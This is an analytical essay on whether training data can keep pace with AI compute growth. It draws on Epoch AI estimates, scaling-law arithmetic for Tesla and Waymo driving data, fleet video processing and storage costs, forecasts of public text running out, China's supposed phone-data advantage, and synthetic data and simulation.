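### Why the chip estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

Using data to late 2025, Epoch AI had earlier estimated that AI computing capacity was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted one steady growth rate to quarterly sales since the start of 2022, a period that includes the rush for chips after the release of ChatGPT. The chips in the dataset total about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, a nearly sixfold increase. The newer estimate starts in 2024, after that surge, so the two estimates cover different periods.

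The earlier estimate also used sales, which are a flow, but described its result as growth in total available capacity, which is a stock. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount added grew 2.7 times.

The stock grew faster because it started small. If it tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents during 2025, it began the year at about 6.7 million, and buyers added 13.3 million. If additions grow 2.5 times in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock's annual growth will gradually approach 2.5 times as well.

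Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, but says the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Traffic and chip sales over six years

Mobile traffic and chip sales are both flows, so their growth rates can be compared directly. The table extends several rates for six years, the length of Ericsson's forecasts. The last column is a calculation, not a forecast.

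| Flow | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Multiple after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile traffic, measured by Ericsson | 1.22 | 42 months | 3.3 |
| All data in IDC's model | 1.25 | 37 months | 3.8 |
| Mobile uplink, forecast by Ericsson | 1.30 | 32 months | 4.8 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, estimated by Epoch AI | 2.5 | 9 months | 244 |

At these rates, the ratio of chip capacity sold to mobile traffic would grow about 74-fold in six years.

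Neither data traffic nor computing power is likely to grow at the rates used in that ratio. Ericsson expects traffic, including fixed wireless access, to grow by a factor of only 2.4 over six years. For chips, the obstacle is money. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, so increasing capacity 2.5 times in a year requires about 1.68 times the spending. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has been growing at about that rate, roughly 70% a year.

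Six years of 68% annual growth would multiply spending by about 22. Epoch AI expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world economy. Spending 22 times as high would equal about a fifth of today's world economy. Chip sales could keep growing much faster than traffic for a few more years, but they are unlikely to grow 2.5-fold every year until 2032 unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

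### How fast training data would have to grow

Training compute doesn't belong in that table because it measures the size of one project, not an amount per year. It should be compared with the amount of data in one training run.

Scaling laws link the two. With Waymo's exponent of 0.44 for driving examples, if compute grows fivefold in a year, the best dataset grows by

5^0.44 ≈ 2.0

Driving data would have to double each year to keep up with compute. The uncertainty in Waymo's exponent gives a range of 1.8 to 2.2 for this yearly factor, as does the uncertainty in the growth of compute. With an exponent of 0.5, close to the one found for language models, the factor would be 5^0.5 ≈ 2.2.

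The calculation also works in reverse. If a developer's data grew only as fast as mobile traffic, 1.22 times a year, it would match compute growth of

1.22^(1/0.44) ≈ 1.6

That is far below 5 but close to 1.7, the factor by which the record grew each year between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. If growth in frontier compute has slowed that much, the best dataset would grow only about 1.26 times a year, and most of the gap would disappear. The apparent shortage therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that has become harder to measure.

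Applying the fivefold growth rate for frontier language models to driving is a further assumption, because a carmaker's training budget may grow faster or slower. The exponent also might not hold for much bigger models, since the largest in Waymo's study had only 118 million parameters.

A developer whose data falls behind can still benefit from more compute by training a larger model. The language-model formula from the opening section gives a rough idea of how much the data shortage reduces that benefit. Suppose a developer starts with Chinchilla's model size and amount of data, and gets five times the compute. Increasing model size and data equally would multiply each by about 2.2. If the data could grow to only 1.22 times its original amount, the developer could make the model 4.1 times as large.

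| Change from Chinchilla | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.163 | None |
| 5 times the compute, split equally | 0.063 | 0.130 | 0.053 |
| 5 times the compute, data up only 1.22 times | 0.052 | 0.154 | 0.041 |

With slow data growth, the developer still gets about three-quarters of the improvement. If both patterns continued for six years, the share would fall to about two-thirds. The formula was fitted to much smaller training runs, so the six-year result is only a rough guide. The larger model would also need more computation to run, which is a serious problem in a car, where a chip with limited power has to make decisions many times a second.

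### Why total data growth may not be the limit

Training data can grow faster than data as a whole, though the comparison with traffic assumes that both grow at the same rate. Developers use only a small part of the data that exists, so they can double their datasets every year by taking a larger share, even if the total doesn't grow.

China's official "high-quality datasets" grew about 2.4 times in 2025, nearly as fast as AI chip sales, while the amount of data the country generated grew 1.27 times.

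Driving leaves room for many more doublings. Tesla owners drive about 4.4 million hours a day, or 1.6 billion a year. That is about 3,600 times the size of Waymo's 447,000-hour dataset. A developer who began with a dataset of that size and expanded it 2.03 times a year (the unrounded rate) would take

ln 3,600 / ln 2.03 ≈ 11.6 years

to reach a single year of Tesla driving, even if the fleet never grew. Growth in the number of connected cars would hardly matter in the meantime.

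AI companies have grown their computing power in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, faster than the world's total, because it obtained a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of that year. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

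On these figures, leading developers would become unable to increase their share of the world's chips years before a self-driving developer had used all the driving recorded by Tesla's cars. If compute grew more slowly, the best dataset size would also grow more slowly. The total supply of recorded driving is therefore unlikely to cause any slowdown in the next few years.

The supply of useful driving could still run short, since most of the 1.6 billion hours are routine. The rarest events may appear only a few times a year in the whole fleet. A company that already records every one would need twice as much driving to collect twice as many, so fleet growth matters for these events.

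### The cost of processing a fleet's video

Taking a larger share of the data eventually meets a different limit, because a model needs computing power to process every token. Elluswamy's estimate of two billion tokens for 30 seconds of Tesla video makes it possible to work out a rough upper figure. One day of driving contains about 530 million such half-minutes:

4.4 million hours × 120 × 2 billion tokens ≈ 10¹⁸ tokens

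For a model with a billion parameters, one pass through this data would take

6 × 10⁹ parameters × 10¹⁸ tokens ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The model would need more than six times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, the largest training run on record, to process a single day of the fleet's driving. With the same compute as GPT-6 Astra, it could process less than four hours.

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can carry out about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, Colossus 2 would need about two months to process the video the fleet records in one day.

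No sensible developer would train this way, because the run would use a billion tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 for language models, and most of the tokens would describe nearly identical stretches of road. The calculation shows why Tesla would have to discard most of its fleet's video even if storage and transmission cost nothing.

The result also depends on how finely the video is divided into tokens. With seven cameras recording 5-megapixel images at an assumed 30 frames a second, two billion tokens means about one token per four-by-four block of pixels. Many image models use 16-by-16 blocks, which would reduce both the tokens and the compute 16-fold. The compute would then be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's total.

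Waymo's research models, which received positions and road outlines instead of images, used 849 tokens for 16 seconds of driving. At that rate, a day of Tesla driving would be about 840 billion tokens, and one training pass with a billion-parameter model would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the figure for raw video.

Another model has to process the images first to find those positions, which reduces the saving. A car can do some of that work as it drives. Epoch AI leaves Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars out of its totals, so the growth rates above omit part of the computing power that turns driving into training data.

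Faster-growing compute would relax this limit over time. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a little over a year after GPT-6 Astra. At the slower pace of 1.7 times a year, it would take about three and a half years. A developer would probably use the extra compute for a larger model or better-chosen clips rather than for every frame from one day.

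### Storage and upload

A company also has to transmit and store the data before training AI models on it, and neither transmission nor storage capacity has grown as fast as computing power.

In 2022, Mobileye divided its 200 petabytes of data between its own systems and Amazon's cloud, and described itself as one of the cloud service's largest customers by volume stored. It used up to 500,000 processor cores to process 500,000 hours of driving a month. If all the cores had run all month, each hour of driving would have taken about 730 hours of work by a single core. The true number was lower, because 500,000 cores was the peak.

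Those cores were general-purpose processors, so the workload can't be converted reliably into H100-equivalents. But at that pace, Mobileye would have needed almost nine months to process one day of driving by Tesla owners. Computing power has become much cheaper since 2022, so the same job would be easier now.

Compressed video of all Tesla driving, at 40 to 80 petabytes a day, would fill a 200-petabyte collection within five days. A year of it would take up 15 to 29 exabytes. That is a tiny part of the world's storage capacity, which IDC forecast at roughly 16,000 exabytes for 2025, but one company would have to pay for it, and most of the video would show uneventful driving.

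Uploading would be more noticeable in total traffic. If a fleet of 8.5 million cars uploaded all of that video, it would amount to 1.2–2.4 exabytes a month, equal to 5–10% of current uplink traffic on the world's mobile networks, though home Wi-Fi could carry much of it.

A company that uploads only selected clips avoids most of this load. If every Tesla sent one 30-second clip a day, the uploads would total 0.02 to 0.04 exabytes a month. They could double every year for several years before becoming a noticeable part of uplink traffic. If cars sent everything, the average car would upload 140 to 280 gigabytes a month, about six to eleven times what the average smartphone sends and receives over mobile networks.

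## Data volumes in forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasters expect AI developers to use up the public supply of human-written text within a few years, though driving data is unlikely to run short soon. Other forecasters have used the number of phone users and the amount of device data to predict which countries would lead in AI.

### When public text might run out

The best-known forecast of a data shortage is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which compares the stock of public text written by people with the amount that language models train on. The figures below come from a later revision, which starts from 2024.

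To estimate how many web pages Google has indexed, they searched for 100 words whose frequency on the web they knew. If one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index has about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes:

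250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published median is 510 trillion, probably because they simulated a range of values for each input.

Villalobos and colleagues then made two adjustments to the figure of 510 trillion tokens. Developers can use only 10–40% of deduplicated web text without making models noticeably worse. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which they treat as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Together, these adjustments give a range of about 150 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the paper, gives a final estimate of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

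To forecast demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One extended the past growth of training datasets, about 2.4 times a year. The other started from training compute. If C = 6 × N × D and a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, then

D = √(20 × C / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole usable stock of text. The median forecast date for such a run was 2028, and the summary gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on more text would use up that stock sooner.

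By the same formula, GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to roughly 56 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the 300 trillion. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 53 times as much compute. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach that level in early 2029. If it grows 1.7-fold a year, as the record for training compute has recently, they will reach it around 2034.

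The true figure for GPT-6 Astra could be well above or below 56 trillion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest models. It repeats the 2026–2032 range as one set of projections, and adds that leading researchers have publicly claimed that high-quality text has already run out.

In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, which proved too pessimistic. It later raised its estimate of the stock about fivefold, after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections such as books and scientific papers. It raised the estimate by another factor of two to five because of evidence that models can learn from repeated text. Both changes came from better ways of using existing text, so a forecaster who tracked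 only how much people were writing would have missed them.

Internet traffic growth would have been an even worse guide. Villalobos and colleagues considered using it, at 24% in 2016, but treated it as an upper limit because most traffic is people consuming content. They assumed instead that the stock of web text grows by 0–10% a year. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, put the growth of data on the internet at about 7%. Some of that growth comes from AI. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has generated over half of newly published online content since January 2025.

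### What phones and cars could add

Villalobos and colleagues left private messages out of their main estimate, although phones produce a great deal of text this way. Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues assume an average of 5.66 words per message, which they convert to 4.5 tokens per message and 165 trillion tokens a year. They seem to have multiplied by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. Dividing gives about 7.1 tokens per message and about 258 trillion tokens a year.

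On either figure, two years of messages would contain more tokens than the usable stock of public text. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will train on them at scale, because this would violate users' privacy and probably face legal challenges. The messages are also split among competing companies, and their quality may be low. Even adding all private messages and closed social media to the stock would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

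The delay is short because demand grows so fast. If datasets grow 2.4 times a year, multiplying the stock by k delays its exhaustion by

ln k / ln 2.4 years

Doubling the stock gains about nine and a half months, and increasing it tenfold gains 2.6 years.

Photos and video are harder to add because they have no natural equivalent in text. Villalobos and colleagues counted one photo, or one second of video, as 30 tokens. This figure is a compromise between one study's finding that an image contains at least as much information as three tokens of text and the hundreds of tokens that image models use per picture. At that rate, they estimated 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and concluded that neither would change the forecast much.

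Villalobos and colleagues' video estimate is lower than their assumptions imply. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 0.95 trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads come to about 280 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. They then used YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to estimate the total for all video. Starting from 280 trillion would give a total of about 4,000 trillion tokens.

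Epoch AI's later estimates give these sources more weight. The Decoder reported an estimate that images, video and audio could triple the available training data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, raises this to ten times or more. It concludes that human-written text may run out before 2030 but data as a whole won't, provided that training on images and video improves valuable abilities about as much as training on text does.

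Estimates of how much data Tesla's fleet produces depend heavily on how video is converted to tokens. At 30 tokens a second, all the driving by Tesla owners in a year would equal about 170 trillion tokens of text, more than half the usable stock. At Elluswamy's figure of two billion tokens per half-minute, the total would be over two million times larger. Neither estimate measures how much a language model would learn from the video.

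Far more recordings could be made if there were demand for them. Manufacturers made seven billion image sensors in 2020, mostly for phones and other consumer cameras. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of these recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about 1,000 times as much video as there is on the web.

Phone and car recordings are most likely to improve AI systems at the activities they capture. Driving footage improves driving models, though with diminishing returns, and videos of people's hands have improved some robots. Speech recordings from phones could help a system understand accents that are rare in its training data. Phone and car recordings are less likely to help with mathematics and programming, because road footage contains no proofs or code, and developers can generate practice problems with answers that a computer can check. Learning from images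 may still help a model somewhat with language. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that different kinds of data can reinforce each other, but say more research is needed to measure how much.

### Phone users as a national advantage

Around 2018, many commentators expected China's phone data to give it a lead in AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that if data was the new oil, China was "the new Saudi Arabia". CSET's *Messier than Oil* quotes this line, then questions whether raw data gives such an advantage.

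The think tank Center for Data Innovation (2019) tried to measure the advantage in a ranking of China, the European Union and the United States. It gave data 25 of the 100 points and hardware 10. For most indicators, each region received points in proportion to its share of the total. For example, China produced 55% of the three regions' device data, so it received 55% of the points for that indicator.

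| Measure | China | EU | US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using mobile payments, 2018 | 525 million | 45 million | 55 million | Center for Data Innovation |
| New data from connected devices, 2018 | 152 EB | 53 EB | 69 EB | Center for Data Innovation |
| New "productivity data", 2018 | 684 EB | 583 EB | 966 EB | Center for Data Innovation |
| Data score, out of 25 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 | Center for Data Innovation |
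| Hardware score, out of 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | Center for Data Innovation |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 2 (Europe) | 50 | Stanford HAI |

China's lead in data came more from its number of users than from data volume. Adding the two volumes in the table gives 1,035 exabytes for the United States and 836 for China. China scored well because it had more broadband subscriptions, more mobile payment users, more device data and looser rules on using data. It would still have ranked first without the points for its rules.

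The device figures also differ greatly from other estimates. The three regions together produced 274 exabytes in this count, but IDC's 2019 forecast implies a world total of about 13.6 zettabytes for 2018, roughly 50 times as much. The two estimates must be based on very different definitions of device data, and the ranking does not show which definition is more relevant to AI.

In their 2021 update, *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, Castro and McLaughlin acknowledged that there is no straightforward way to measure the data available for AI in a country. But they kept the 25-point weight and updated the count of mobile payment users to 577 million in China and 64 million in the United States. They expected China to catch up with the United States eventually, and the EU to stay behind both, unless American and European policy changed significantly.

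So far, this looks largely right. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one, compared with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Europe produced two notable models in 2025, fewer than South Korea's five. These model counts come from a list that Epoch AI selects by hand, so they are only a rough measure of national strength.

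The prediction's success is weak evidence that phone data is important. China had nearly ten times as many mobile payment users as the United States in 2018, yet its best models were far behind five years later. Leading language models learn mainly from public text, which developers in many countries can download, and records of bike rides and restaurant bills add little. Phone data may have helped Chinese companies more with recommendations or fraud detection, which comparisons of leading models don't measure.

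A ranking that gave hardware more weight wouldn't have predicted China's rise either. If data had counted for 10 points and hardware for 25, the American lead over China in the 2019 ranking would have grown from about 12 points to 19. China caught up despite a low hardware score and much less private investment in AI, $12.4 billion compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. A single national score can't separate the effects of data, chips, money and skilled researchers.

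MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), by Matt Sheehan, offered a more useful way to compare countries. Sheehan divided data into five dimensions:

- Quantity depends on the number of users. WeChat had 1.1 billion, mostly in China, and Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide.
- Depth is how many parts of a person's life the data covers, such as travel, meals and appointments.
- Quality includes both accuracy and whether a computer can easily read the records.
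- Diversity is the range of people, languages and situations in the data.
- Access is whether companies or the government can obtain the data, for instance from street cameras.

The South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reports that Sheehan judged China and the United States to be tied on data quantity, with China ahead on depth and access and the United States ahead on quality and diversity. He called the assessment "relatively subjective" and asked readers to suggest ways of measuring each dimension. The assessment made no overall prediction that later events could confirm or refute.

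He did say that such comparisons could matter less if the approach behind DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system that had learned from games against itself, worked widely. In that case, he wrote, user data could lose value while advanced chips and research talent became more valuable.

### Training data that nobody recorded

Language models have since moved in the direction Sheehan described. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model judges the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and produced trillions of tokens of attempts, or very roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human one.

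This method needs extra computing power because the model must generate each attempt before learning from it, and sometimes another model has to judge the result. More chips can therefore make up for a shortage of recordings, but only in tasks where someone can build a reliable test of success.

Reinforcement learning seems to have kept progress going when good web text was scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that more internet data would have sped up progress in 2025, but that new methods kept up the overall pace. It separates three kinds of shortage: quantity (too few examples of a familiar kind), quality (examples that aren't good enough), and coverage (no examples of a needed skill). Recording more routine driving or ordinary phone calls mainly addresses quantity.

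Forethought goes much further, expecting AI systems that automate AI research to invent methods that learn a job from as few examples as a person needs. It estimates that companies could then collect the necessary data within a few months. Nobody has built such methods yet. In the meantime, Forethought thinks developers may need to record researchers' computer screens to teach models how AI research is done. These recordings would be valuable, but they would add very little to global totals of device data.

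The evidence that synthetic data (data generated by AI systems) helps is weaker for pre-training, when a model learns from a huge general collection of data, than for the later stage when developers refine its skills. Stanford HAI reports that mixing real and synthetic data can speed up training five to ten times at scale, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Training entirely on synthetic data has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but not for large general-purpose models.

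Choosing better data can also reduce the amount a model needs. Stanford HAI's main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4. Stanford HAI says the two models achieve comparable results on several tests, including a mathematics competition. Careful data selection evidently achieved a lot with a small model, but Stanford HAI's chart still shows a gap on that competition, with 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4.

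A driving simulator can test for success by checking whether the car crashed or left the road. It can also generate recoveries from mistakes, which recordings of human drivers rarely contain. Tesla uses a generative simulator to create driving data that no car recorded, and Waymo does so by making corrected versions of recorded events.

The main objection is that these simulators themselves learn from real recordings. A program can simulate a board game perfectly because the rules are complete, but no set of rules covers everything pedestrians and drivers do. A generative simulator may get an event wrong if its training data included nothing similar, and a car trained in the simulator could then learn the wrong response. Villalobos and colleagues also cite research in which models trained repeatedly on AI output produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic results, although including real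 data reduced the problem.

Simulation changes which recordings are useful more than it removes the need for them. Routine footage becomes more useful because it can train the simulator, which can then generate many variations of one dangerous event. If the variations are realistic, a developer needs fewer recordings of each rare event, but still needs real driving data to check the simulated events, especially in places with unfamiliar roads or driving customs.

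### Better indicators than bytes

A forecaster who wants to know whether device data is improving AI could follow several more direct measures.

| Indicator | What it would reveal | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or clips selected for training | How much data reaches a model | Occasional figures, such as XPeng's 20 million clips and Waymo's research dataset |
| New situations per hour | Whether more recording still adds anything | No regular figures; Tesla described its triggers in 2021 |
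| Error per added hour | How much a model gains from more data | Research results from Nvidia and others, but not for commercial systems |
| Recorded hours that one simulated hour replaces | How far simulation can substitute for driving | No standard measure |
| Spending on data compared with chips | Whether developers find data scarce | Scattered reports of licensing deals |

The first indicator is the easiest to publish, but developers of the largest language models are disclosing it less. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) collects Epoch AI's figures for many models. It counts unique examples instead of bytes, so an example counts once even if a model trains on it several times. The unit differs by field (for example, images for vision and timesteps for games), so readers can't use the figures to tell whether a driving model has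 more data than a language model.

The number of new situations per hour would be more informative, but companies would first have to agree on what counts as new. They could run the same reference model on every recording and count the clips where its prediction is badly wrong. The model would have to stay fixed, because a better one would make fewer mistakes even if the roads were just as varied. The count would also include some clips that are confusing but not new, and Dimlioglu and colleagues found that choosing clips by uncertainty did worse than choosing at random.

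The reduction in error per added hour of data comes closest to what a forecaster needs. In Nvidia's study, the last 4,096 hours reduced the average error by 2.4 centimetres, or about 0.006 millimetres per hour. A forecaster would also need this figure for each manoeuvre and a closed-loop counterpart, such as the change in crashes per million simulated miles.

Forecasters could detect a data shortage early by tracking what companies spend, even if those companies keep their datasets secret. In its summary of the text forecast, Epoch AI noted that leading laboratories spent far more on computing power than on data, and it expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Some companies are now paying for text, as Amazon did in a licensing agreement with the New York Times in May 2025. Forecasters would need to know how much developers spend on data in total, including recordings, expert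 demonstrations and the tests used in reinforcement learning.
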